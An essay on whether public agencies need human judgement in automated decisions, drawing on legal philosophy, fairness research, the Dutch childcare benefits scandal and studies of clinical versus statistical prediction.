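Lawmakers write rules before they know which cases will come up. Defenders of human intervention conclude that someone must interpret the rule when an unforeseen case arises, for example by deciding whether caring for a dying parent is "good cause" for a late claim. Many add that claimants deserve a decision on the merits of their own case. These arguments usually appear together but have different grounds. The first depends on rules being incomplete, while someone could make the second even under a perfectly clear rule.

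### Vehicles in the park

Hart explained the need for interpretation with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". A general word has a core of settled cases and a margin where competent speakers can disagree about whether it applies. Studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not help in the margin, because its ordinary use is unsettled there.

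The margin exists because drafters have limited foresight and unsettled aims, which in Hart's view also make discretion unavoidable. For example, people who banned vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful had cars in mind, and never considered how much peace they would give up to let children drive toy cars. Whoever decides the toy car case must make that choice for the first time.

An agency can reduce the doubt by adding a second rule about how to read the first, but it can't end it, because, as Hart argued, rules of interpretation also consist of general words. If the second rule defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a working motor, it excludes roller skates but leaves someone to decide about an electric bicycle with a flat battery. This is a strong reason to want a human interpreter, since writing more rules into the software can't settle every case.

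Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in 1958 that even the core of a rule's meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but a reader who knows why the park bans vehicles may doubt that the ban applies. If Fuller was right, people interpret rules even when the words look plain.

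Software usually produces a result whether or not anyone has considered the case. A gate that opens for anything without a number plate will admit a toy car, so its programmer will have accidentally settled Hart's question of whether a toy car is a vehicle. Hart criticised lawyers who deliberately did something similar by fixing a term's meaning for every later case. This made the law more predictable, but only by deciding future cases that the lawyers knew nothing about.

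Dworkin gave a fuller account of how an interpreter should choose. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it, a judge thinks of theories that could resolve the case, checks them against earlier decisions and discards those that do not match most of the important ones. Among the theories that fit, the judge prefers the one that gives the law its best moral justification. Suppose earlier decisions admitted an electric wheelchair to the park and excluded a motorcycle, and someone now arrives on an electric scooter. The wheelchair decision rules out the theory that the ban covers every motor. The judge might still think the rule protects quiet, which would admit the scooter, or that it protects walkers from fast traffic, which would exclude it. To choose, the judge needs a view about what matters to the people who use the park.

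Neither Hart nor Dworkin had any reason to ask whether the interpreter must be human. A statistical model could probably help check a theory against earlier decisions. Comparing theories on moral grounds is harder to delegate, although researchers now test language models on legal interpretation, and their results are more relevant to this question than anything Hart or Dworkin wrote.

### Binns on judging a case by itself

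Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. By this he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. This would be a reason for human involvement even where the rules are clear.

The idea of justice in the individual case has a long history. Binns (2019) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that Aristotle held that like cases deserve like treatment, but also that nobody can speak correctly in general terms about some things, including human behaviour. German lawyers call justice in the individual case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the US Supreme Court connected individual assessment with respect for each person's "unique personality".

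Individual justice differs from consistency, which requires the same answer in like cases. Most statistical models are consistent because the same input produces the same output until someone retrains them. Consistency alone has little value, however, because it does not settle which similarities between cases matter. An agency could consistently refuse every claim posted on a Tuesday, even though the day of posting has no bearing on whether a claim is valid.

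Justice in the individual case differs from equality between groups, and from the principle that people should not lose out through circumstances they did not choose. A college follows that principle when it gives extra credit to applicants who sat an exam in their second language. It can do this by adding a fixed number of points, without considering any applicant individually.

Computer scientists have a measure called "individual fairness", which sounds like what Binns wants. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012. Someone first defines a distance *d(x, y)* that expresses how different two people, *x* and *y*, are for the purposes of the decision. The model *M* gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and the rule is

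*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*,

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two claimants are only 0.1 apart, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most 0.1. The formula protects similar people from very different treatment, but somebody still has to supply *d*, and Binns reports that this difficulty has held back its use.

Binns argues that even a model that satisfied the formula would fail to provide individual justice, because individual fairness is a very fine-grained kind of group fairness. Suppose a model uses 40 recorded facts about each claimant. Two people who match on all 40 receive the same result, because the model bases both results on the outcomes of earlier people with similar records. Adding another hundred facts would make the groups smaller, but the model would still decide by group.

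In computer science, a "decision problem" is a yes-or-no question about inputs from a range defined in advance. Binns thinks individual justice cannot take this form, because a case may call for information and reasoning that nobody provided for. He wants to keep a human in the loop because a person can look at facts that the algorithm ignores and consider mitigating circumstances in ways that it could not.

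Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with the other kinds. If two reviewers judge each case entirely on its own merits, they may well decide similar cases differently, and the claimant who loses will have a fair complaint about consistency. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) offers the partial defence that contradictory decisions in what appears to be the same type of case do not always show that judges are inconsistent. The cases may differ in some way that the category hides. But nobody can tell this from the category alone, and a reviewer can always claim a difference.

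Binns also warns that agencies may apply human judgement unevenly. For instance, if an agency sends only disputed refusals to a reviewer, claimants who do not object never receive individual justice. An agency that gave everyone the same automated treatment would at least avoid that inequality.

### What the data leave out

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation changes what people are deciding, because it moves attention towards things an agency can count. Designers remove whatever the software cannot process, and the remaining record shows what someone did but not why. Solove and Matsumi therefore reject the assumption, common among supporters of automation, that software makes the same decision as an official but with fewer mistakes.

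Their clearest example is criminal sentencing. A judge has to decide what sentence would be just, and there may be no correct answer. Software can instead estimate how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Lawyers and researchers then argue about whether the estimate is accurate, and may forget to ask how much, if at all, that risk should affect the sentence. The estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because prison itself affects whether a person reoffends, so no one can fully predict the risk without knowing the sentence the prediction is supposed to inform.

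College admissions show the same shift with lower stakes. An admissions office would be most consistent if it looked only at grades and test scores, but most colleges also want some students with unusual experience and a mix of interests in each entering class. Solove and Matsumi think machines are bad at combining general consistency with occasional exceptions. They even see some value in human inconsistency, because a prejudice that affects some decisions does less harm than one that software applies to everybody.

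The argument describes a tendency of institutions that doesn't depend on software. Solove and Matsumi's own example of crude measurement is a magazine's ranking of American law schools, and an official who checks boxes on a paper form also loses the applicant's reasons. A language model doesn't need countable facts, but an agency that wants to compare, rank and audit thousands of decisions may ask the model to turn each applicant's letter into a score, which would lose those reasons again.

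### Deciding which cases are alike

Binns objects to models comparing people, while other critics accept comparison but think models do it badly. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's *Proceed with Caution* (2021) starts from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, and argues that algorithms often violate it when a society has treated some groups unjustly.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe a mortgage lender whose software accurately predicts whether applicants will repay. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district with poor schools and a polluting highway, where lenders once refused loans on racial grounds. Another applicant has the same risk of default but has faced no comparable disadvantage. The software recommends refusing them all. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the cases differ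 morally, because injustice explains the risk in some and not in others, even though the software appears to treat like cases alike.

Removing race and gender from the data would not solve this, because other facts can stand in for them. American neighbourhoods where lenders once refused to lend have more pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter today, and even the average temperature of a street can carry information about race. Removing race also makes it harder to see how much past discrimination affects the results.

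A lender could reply that it cares only about the chance of repayment, and that these applicants are alike in that respect. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that choosing this basis for comparison is already a moral decision that no formula can make. They want a person to consider whether the prediction should determine the outcome, to look for alternatives to approval and refusal, such as a more lenient rate, and sometimes to suspend judgement until more information is available. They accept that this person may be biased too.

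Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument supports human judgement at a different stage from Binns's. Designers could collect better information about childcare and housing and decide how it should count, so much of the human judgement would happen before anyone applied. This would address part of their complaint but none of Binns's, because the improved model would still assess each applicant by comparison with others.

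### Schauer's objection

The main objection to individual justice is that humans cannot provide it either. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defended generalisation in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. *Profiling, Good and Bad* (Harvard Magazine, 2004) reports his example of insurers, who set premiums by generalising about groups of drivers. Most people accept this as a fact of life.

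Schauer also argued that knowledge of an individual depends on generalisation even when it seems direct. A reviewer who believes a detailed letter is relying on the view that detailed letters tend to be true. If she thinks the writer, who cares for a relative, had little time for paperwork, she is drawing on what she knows about other carers. Without such beliefs she could not evaluate the letter. So when people demand a decision on a case's "own merits", they may only be asking the decision-maker to consider more of its features.

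Liu and Liang (2020) support this with the example of judging whether two people are a couple. Someone might infer it from a remark one makes to the other, or from seeing them stand together. The remark only makes the conclusion more probable, though it seems more direct, and in some cases a statistic would be better evidence than a remark.

This objection defeats the strictest version of Binns's idea, which would forbid any use of earlier cases. Nobody could meet that standard, and an experienced reviewer who did would be worse than a new one. Defenders of individual justice therefore need to explain which generalisations are objectionable, or what a person does besides generalising.

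One reply concerns people's control over what happens to them. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) imagines a concert where 99 per cent of the audience did not buy a ticket. If a court convicts someone on that figure alone, it makes no difference whether they paid. Geddes also compares two kinds of evidence about a ride-sharing car that hit a pedestrian. In the first case, an eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time says the car was an Uber. In the second, 80 per cent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The probability is the same, but people regard the eyewitness as a more legitimate basis for liability. If market share were enough, a smaller rival such as Lyft would have little reason to drive more safely, since Uber would pay for Lyft's accidents.

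Schauer's supporters can point out that an eyewitness's reliability is also a statistic. Still, the examples show a difference between evidence connected to what a person did and evidence only about the people they resemble. This gives an agency a reason to ignore some facts, such as nationality, even if they improve its predictions. Ignoring them does not require a human decision-maker, because a programmer could exclude them from a model.

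A better reply in defence of human reviewers is that a person can recognise that something is relevant even if nobody listed it beforehand. A reviewer who learns of an unusual circumstance can see that it matters, ask a further question because of it and change her idea of what the case is about. A model with a fixed set of inputs cannot do this. Adding more inputs would not help, because they have to be chosen in advance, just as the questions on a form have to be written before the claimant fills it in.

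Schauer could respond that the reviewer recognises the new feature only because she already has general beliefs about what excuses people. That seems right, and a circumstance that excuses one claimant ought to excuse another in the same position. But she is then arguably revising the categories she started with, which is different from sorting people into them. Schauer wrote in 2018, in a passage that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach quote, that decision-makers ascribe likeness to cases rather than discover it. If so, counting features cannot settle which features should make two cases alike.

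Binns's claim, in this weaker form, holds for software that applies written rules and for ordinary statistical models, but it is much less secure for a language model, which is not limited to listed facts. A human reviewer with the same freedom to treat anything as relevant can be swayed by fluent writing or a familiar surname, perhaps without noticing.

### All or nothing in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the best-known recent case of officials failing to do justice to individuals, the harshest decisions resulted from how people wrote and interpreted a statute. An algorithm was also involved, and many people remember the affair as an algorithm scandal.

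Under a 2005 law, Dutch parents received a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimate of the coming year's costs. They had to pay part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it, and the tax office checked afterwards. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, quotes Article 26 of the law in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). If the allowance was revised and money had to be recovered, the parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery".

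The tax office took an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who could not prove the hours of care or their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Officials could go back five years, and some families had received about €30,000 a year. NL Times describes a 2015 case in which a court upheld a demand for €27,554 because the parents had €77.32 outstanding. The court held that any outstanding amount, however small, was enough.

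The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation and also contains the country's highest general administrative court, had warned legislators against passing the law without a hardship clause. The Council for the Judiciary feared that such a clause would lead to frequent appeals. Parliament included only a narrow clause, which covered the effects of a test of people's assets and did not help parents who were missing a receipt.

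Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed and the Council of State confirmed the office's approach. Parents won 23.2 per cent of all 16,753 childcare allowance cases from 2010 to 2019, according to a later review by a group of Dutch judges, reported by NL Times. On 23 October 2019, the Council of State changed its reading of Article 26 in two judgments. It applied the principle of proportionality and general principles of good administration, although the article's wording stayed the same until January 2021.

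The reversal supports Fuller more than it supports the view that plain words need no interpretation. Article 26 obliged parents to pay the full sum that the revision produced, but it arguably did not require the tax office to set the allowance at zero because of a small gap in the evidence. *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) quotes a critic who argued that the law had never obliged the office to reclaim €10,000 over €10, so the courts had no duty to approve it. *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reports that the chairman of the Council of State's administrative law division apologised for keeping to the strict line too long.

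The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), also criticised legislators for an inflexible law, the tax office for running the allowance as a mass process, and the courts for applying the law more ruthlessly than it required. Human judges could interpret the statute and had individual parents' cases before them, but for years most of them reached the same result as a crude program would have.

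The risk model did a different kind of harm. From about 2011, the tax office used software that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications to select suspicious ones for closer checks. The software used citizenship as one of its indicators and selected applicants of foreign origin for these checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the system had used discriminatory data and broken the GDPR. The parliamentary inquiry did not examine this model because risk profiles that used nationality were outside its remit.

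The model affected who had to prove their claim, while the statute and its interpretation determined what a parent lost if the proof was incomplete. Had the tax office chosen families for checks at random, those with a missing document would still have faced ruin, and had it reclaimed only the unproven part, applicants of foreign origin would still have faced more checks than others. A parent whom the model selected and who then could not find a receipt suffered both harms. Automation may also have played some part in the recoveries, since the Dutch children's ombudsman said that much of the tax office's decision-making was fully automated, according to the NL Times article *Dutch Tax authority ignored children's rights when abolishing childcare allowance*.

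Officials also generalised without a model. A special anti-fraud team assumed that 80 per cent of the recipients it investigated were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", and the tax office stopped the allowance for whole groups of parents. The office investigated one childminding agency and eventually found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019, it judged some 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, a label that prevented them from arranging a payment plan. The Venice Commission repeats the inquiry's finding that the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of these cases, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded the reason or had not told the parents what it was. Schauer defended only generalisations with a sound statistical basis, so his argument does not justify such practices.

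In 2017 the tax office's chief legal adviser described serious problems in an internal memo. The finance ministry left the memo out of the factsheets it prepared for the responsible minister in 2019, and parliament received the full text only in December 2020. Legislators broadened the hardship clause in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. In July 2025, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported on a bill to stop penalising people for honest mistakes. By then, the estimated cost of compensation had reached €14 billion.

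## Experience and reasoning without fixed steps

The Dutch judges had the parents' files, but for years this made little difference. Access to an individual case helps only if the reader can tell what matters in it. Many defenders of human intervention think that people learn this by doing the work, and that nobody can fully write down what they have learned. Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. If it cannot be fully written down, programmers cannot reduce it to rules, but it doesn't follow that software could never acquire it, or something that works as well, in another way.

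### Seven elements of judgement

In *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023) divide practical wisdom into parts and ask which ones an automated system could have. The framework comes from work on professional judgement by the Swedish philosopher Jonna Bornemark, one of the paper's four authors. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its examples are mostly nurses, a fisherman and a baker, but the elements fit a caseworker well enough.

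"Not-knowing" means staying aware that there is more to a situation than anyone has established. A good emergency nurse remembers that a routine complaint may hide something serious. A caseworker with the same habit would treat the letter about the dying parent as incomplete, and might wonder whether the claimant has missed other deadlines. Koutsikouri and colleagues think automated systems cannot do this, because such systems work from known data towards goals they cannot change.

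Emotions show people what is important. A caseworker who feels uneasy about one flat sentence in a letter may telephone before refusing the claim, although strong emotion can also make her overlook the rest of the file. Sensory perception might let her notice in an interview that a claimant cannot read the form he is holding. The authors think neither emotion nor sensory perception transfers to a machine. A machine can record the claimant's voice, but they argue that a recording is cut off from the way a living person makes sense of what she hears.

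A caseworker's lived experience is the stock of earlier cases, her own and her colleagues', that she uses to understand a new one. Machine learning also draws on past decisions and finds patterns that people miss, so the authors expect the two to complement each other. Intuition lets an experienced fisherman choose a spot in unfamiliar waters from the wind, tide and temperature without consciously working it out. It also lets a caseworker sense that something is wrong with a file before she can say what. The authors concede that machines have part of this ability, since machines also recognise patterns without conscious thought, but they believe that human intuition takes in far more of the social context.

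The last two elements are *episteme* and *techne*. *Episteme* is general, theoretical knowledge, such as the law on benefits, and the authors regard it as AI's strength. *Techne* is the know-how of producing something, such as a clear decision letter, and they say it transfers readily. Their own example makes this doubtful, because the baker who has made many loaves cannot pass on the details of the perfect one, so presumably only the recipe transfers.

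Koutsikouri and colleagues describe good judgement as moving between all seven elements and weighing them against each other. When an apprentice cannot read the recipe, the baker shows practical wisdom by helping in a way that builds confidence without causing shame. Judgement also has a collective side, which includes knowing whom to ask.

The paper is less convincing about machines. It describes AI as calculation and rational logic, giving 1+1=2 as an example. That description suits software that compares two dates but hardly fits a language model. The paper also argues that current systems lack emotion, a central part of judgement, because they are not alive. This shows that a machine would reach its decision differently, but not that the decision would be worse. A human reviewer who works from a paper file also decides without seeing or hearing the claimant.

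### Dreyfus on how experts leave rules behind

Decades earlier, the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a more detailed case against rule-following machines, much of it with his brother Stuart, an engineer. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that learners rely less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they improve. In the best-known version of their model, the five stages are novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert.

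Dreyfus (2004) explains in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* that teaching starts with features a beginner can recognise out of context. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, and a new caseworker counts days and consults a list of accepted reasons. The advanced beginner also picks up signs that depend on the situation, such as the sound of an engine or the tone of a letter. The competent caseworker notices more features and signs than she can handle, so she chooses which to concentrate on and feels responsible if she chooses badly. The proficient caseworker sees immediately that a claim is about caring but still has to work out what to do. An expert also sees immediately what to do, just as an experienced driver eases off the accelerator before a bend without comparing alternatives.

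The brothers used this model against expert systems, the software of the 1980s that applied rules obtained from specialists. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986), in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, blamed the limits of these programs on a misunderstanding of expertise. A specialist who has to state her rules falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner. According to notes on Dreyfus (1998), *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Hubert Dreyfus added that expertise may consist of a massive number of special cases, so that extracting rules would never end. He cited a checkers program that still played worse than experts after 35 years of work on its rules. But another program, Chinook, had already won the man-machine world championship in checkers in 1994. It searched many moves ahead and used a huge store of solved endgames, so it did not need to imitate an expert's intuition.

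In an article on the history of AI, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted researchers who wanted computers to manipulate symbols by logic with those who wanted to simulate neurons and let the machine learn. They doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do without human needs and a human body. That doubt is separate from their model of expertise, which doesn't support it. If an expert's knowledge really is a mass of special cases, a system that learns from many cases seems a reasonable way to approximate it.

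Another difficulty with using Dreyfus to defend human reviewers is that people usually want a human to intervene when a case is abnormal. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) repeats the brothers' claim that when things are going normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". The brothers did expect experts to examine their intuitions when they had time, but the effortless skill they admired works best in normal cases, where a reviewer is least needed.

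### What "non-linear" can mean

Writers who call human reasoning non-linear may mean quite different things. Lawyers often mean that they go back and forth between the facts and the rule. The German jurist Karl Engisch wrote in 1943 of the lawyer's gaze wandering between the two. A British dispute about "poppers", a recreational drug, is an example. Noto La Diega (2018), in *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, recounts that Parliament meant to ban them in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, and the Act's broad definition seemed to cover them. The government's drug advisers then explained that poppers affect the nervous system only indirectly, and concluded that they were not psychoactive in the Act's sense. The indirect effect changed how people read the definition, and under the new reading it determined whether poppers were covered.

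The reviewer does something similar with the late claim. The letter leads her to ask whether "good cause" includes exhaustion, so she rereads it to see who was awake with the parent at night. A fixed sequence of checks does not allow this. A language model can revise its reading of both the rule and the letter, so the issue for such a model is how well it does this.

Another meaning is abduction, or guessing at an explanation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term to distinguish this from deduction, which draws conclusions that follow from premises, and induction, which infers general relationships from examples. In *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, Ponce Solé supports his "reserve of humanity" by arguing that rule-based software performs deduction, machine learning performs induction, and neither is capable of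 abduction.

Suppose a claimant has met every deadline for six years. Then one form arrives late, in someone else's handwriting, from a town with a large hospital. A reviewer may guess that someone in the family is ill and telephone to find out. The file does not prove this, but an illness would explain the delay, the handwriting and the town.

Ponce Solé takes his definition of abduction from a textbook on artificial intelligence, but the textbook's examples count against his argument. They are a software agent that works out why a light has failed and a tutoring program that tries to explain a student's answers. Software can choose the best explanation from a list supplied by a programmer. Thinking of an explanation that isn't on any list is harder, but language models now propose such explanations freely, and researchers can test them. People's explanations also need testing, including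 that of the Dutch officials who took missing paperwork as a sign of fraud.

Noto La Diega prefers a third meaning, holistic intuition, which he takes from the Dreyfus brothers. He argues that a judge lives in a world that is incomplete, imprecise and unreliable, and learns from it in ways that nobody can code. He thinks training a machine on millions of statutes and judgments would be unlikely to produce the same result. He discusses a model that predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy, and calls an error rate of 21 per cent "utterly unacceptable" in human rights cases. He also notes that the model worked from published judgments, so judges had already selected and interpreted the facts. This second objection is stronger, because the error rate means little until someone establishes how often two competent judges would disagree about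 the same cases. Noto La Diega acknowledges that progress in AI might soon prove his view of interpretation wrong.

In mathematics, "non-linear" has an exact meaning that gives humans no advantage. A simple linear model adds up its inputs with fixed weights, for example

*score = w₁ × days late + w₂ × age*,

so one more day of delay changes the score by the same amount for everybody. A neural network passes its inputs through layers, and each layer computes

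*h = σ(Wx + b)*,

where *x* is the list of inputs, *W* and *b* contain numbers that training adjusts, and *σ* is a non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without *σ*, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear steps amounts to a single linear step. With it, the effect of a fifth day's delay can depend on whether the claimant was caring for someone.

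Nobody writes the rules that such a network follows, and often nobody can state them afterwards. The contrast between fluid human thought and rigid machine steps is therefore most accurate for rule-based software.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepted that machine learning had escaped the rigidity of earlier AI but denied that it could judge. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what computers do "reckoning". A reckoning system manipulates representations, perhaps with extraordinary power, but has no commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. In the abstract for a University of Copenhagen talk, *Reckoning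 and Judgment*, Smith maintained that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to what judgment requires.

Smith's requirements for judgment concern the thinker's relation to the world. Someone who judges can tell a thing from its description and the actual from the merely possible, and cares about getting these distinctions right because something is at stake. Suppose the letter gives one date for the parent's death and a hospital record gives another. A reckoning system might lower its estimate of the probability that the claim is genuine, while a reviewer who judges knows that a real person died on a particular day, so at least one of the documents must be wrong.

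A developer could instruct a language model to notice the conflict and ask the claimant about it. Smith would reply that the model still had no stake in the answer. This makes his position hard to refute with examples of successful decisions, but also less useful to an agency, which mainly wants to know whether and when a lack of commitment leads to worse decisions. Smith gave no clear test for whether a task needs judgment or only reckoning. He also treated judgment as an ideal that people often fall short of, and an official with forty files to close by evening may do little more than reckon.

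### Meehl and the broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experienced people predict better than a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed some 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one study, a formula that used only an aptitude test and the student's rank at school predicted new college students' grades at least as well as counsellors who had much more information, including interviews and test results.

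Later research supported him. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts often did equally well, but they were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. One reason is that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, while the weight a person gives it changes with mood, fatigue and the previous case.

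Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people depart from a formula. In his example, an equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data. The reviewer who reads about the dying parent seems to be in the same position as someone who hears the doctor's report.

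But Meehl had good reason to choose a fracture as his example, because a doctor can establish it with near certainty and everyone knows that it keeps people from going to the cinema. Most of the exceptions that experts claim to see are less certain in both respects. A recruiter who rejects a well-qualified applicant for seeming evasive, for example, is unsure both that he was evasive and that evasive people do the job badly. Meehl and his colleagues warned that experts left to themselves find too many exceptions, so their corrections do more harm than good. Field studies of overrides can show whether this happens in public agencies.

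Meehl compared predictions with events that later happened or failed to happen, but no later event shows that caring for a parent was a good cause for a late claim. His findings apply to the factual parts of the decision, such as whether the letter is truthful. They don't settle how much hardship should excuse a delay. In the broken-leg example, too, a person has an advantage only over a system that cannot read the doctor's note.

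### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of fire commanders, expected to disagree about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and intensive care nurses largely meet these conditions, but stock pickers do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted, because confidence can grow even when neither condition is met.

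Benefit officers meet the conditions for reliable intuition in some of their tasks. An officer who thinks a form lacks a document will find out within minutes whether she is right, so her sense for incomplete files is probably reliable. If she believes a claimant is lying and refuses the claim, she may never learn the truth. Appeals correct some mistakes, but they come months later and only from people who object. She can learn from appeal decisions what a tribunal accepts as good cause, though officers in many agencies may never see them.

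A judge with years in court may read a hesitant witness's lawyer very well, because the next question shows whether she was right. She gets much worse feedback on her predictions about reoffending. The results take years to appear, often nobody reports them to her, and she cannot learn what a defendant she imprisoned would have done if free. Recruiters see how the people they hired perform, but not how those they rejected would have performed. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists court judges and personnel selectors, along with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, among the professions with poor records of expert judgement.

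Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them. Similarly, an officer who suspects a claimant may demand ten extra documents and, when the claimant fails to produce one, take the failure as proof that the suspicion was sound.

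The two conditions also suit machine learning, since training a model requires regular cues and recorded outcomes. Software could therefore often learn the same tasks in which an official's intuition deserves most trust, provided the agency records the cues. People keep an advantage where important cues are not recorded, such as the empty kitchen a caseworker sees on a home visit.

Intuition is also a problem in law, because an official who cannot say how she reached a decision cannot give the claimant an honest account of it. Koutsikouri acknowledges this in University of Gothenburg's *Interaction between human judgment and AI*, describing the human mind as often an unexplainable "black box". Brożek (2023) goes further in *A New Perspective on Law's Rationality*. He argues that all human decisions are intuitive, even those people consciously think over, and that the social environment makes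 them more or less rational. If he is right, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal help the late claimant more than any special quality in the reviewer's thinking, and an agency could apply both to decisions made with software.

### Judgement as something that runs out

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend the use of intuition with systems whose workings nobody can follow. Their main example is the military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, which might make a human hesitate to shoot. They stress that people can be stopped by something important even when they are not looking for it. A reviewer who opens the file to check two dates and is stopped by the letter shows this sensitivity.

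Wood and Rebera call such abilities uncodifiable, and add that engineers would probably have coded them into the machines if they could. But they also say that an opaque system partly determines its own program by learning from data, so a machine might learn an ability that nobody can write down as rules. They argue more persuasively that an operator supervising a system can get to know it as a handler knows a dog, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. This takes long practice with the same system, which an agency would keep interrupting if it replaced its software every year.

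Their most original idea is that judgement is a limited resource. Fatigue, stress and overload deplete it, and an inexperienced person uses more of it on the same decision. They therefore advise people not to use an opaque system by default, and to delegate to one only if they would otherwise run out of judgement before making the decisions that matter. They picture a meter that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, since anything left over means the delegation was unnecessary. The rule is meant to keep people from losing their skills.

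If a benefit office followed this advice, a reviewer with almost no judgement left would handle the last claims of the day. The advice also relies on tired people to notice how tired they are, although Wood and Rebera expect superiors to step in when someone cannot. A manager who took their premise seriously might do better to use simple software to count the days, starting first thing in the morning, and give the reviewer fewer letters to read.

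## Empathy and being heard

With fewer letters to read, the reviewer could give each one proper attention. Many people also want empathy from her, and they doubt that software can have any. In arguments about automated decisions, the word "empathy" covers three different claims.

Some people use "empathy" to mean that the reviewer understands the claimant's situation. If she knows what caring for a dying parent is like, she knows that post can lie unopened for a week, and this helps her judge whether five days is a long delay. Others mean that she feels something for the claimant, which gives her a motive to be lenient or to take more trouble over the case. Others care mainly that the claimant told the story to a person who listened, even if the reviewer then refuses the claim.

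A person can understand someone, feel for them or listen to them without doing the other two. A skilled fraudster understands his victims but feels nothing for them. A reviewer may pity a claimant whose situation she has misread, and a receptionist can listen patiently to a claimant without having the power to decide the claim.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives empathy as one of three reasons for human oversight of AI, along with correcting bias and making someone accountable. Its workplace example is similar to the late claim. An employee misses deadlines after a personal loss, and an empathetic manager offers flexibility where software would record only poor performance. But the manager may only have information that the software lacks, as with a letter that nobody gave it. The paper's example of a teacher is stronger, because no record contained the relevant fact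 until the teacher cared enough to ask. A student keeps doing badly, and the teacher talks to the student instead of assuming laziness, and learns of a learning disability or of siblings who need looking after.

### A duty to forgive

*Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) contains the fullest legal argument for empathy. Ranchordás defines empathy as the ability to acknowledge, understand and respond to other people's situations, and thinks officials can improve at it with practice. Empathy in this sense is mostly understanding, with some feeling.

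Ranchordás starts with people who make mistakes on forms. Governments design online services for a capable adult with a good internet connection, but almost anyone can fall short of that for a while because of illness, poverty or a death in the family. Officials sometimes overlooked a first mistake. Software that applies the rules automatically doesn't allow this, so she wants the law to protect the leniency that used to depend on an official's goodwill.

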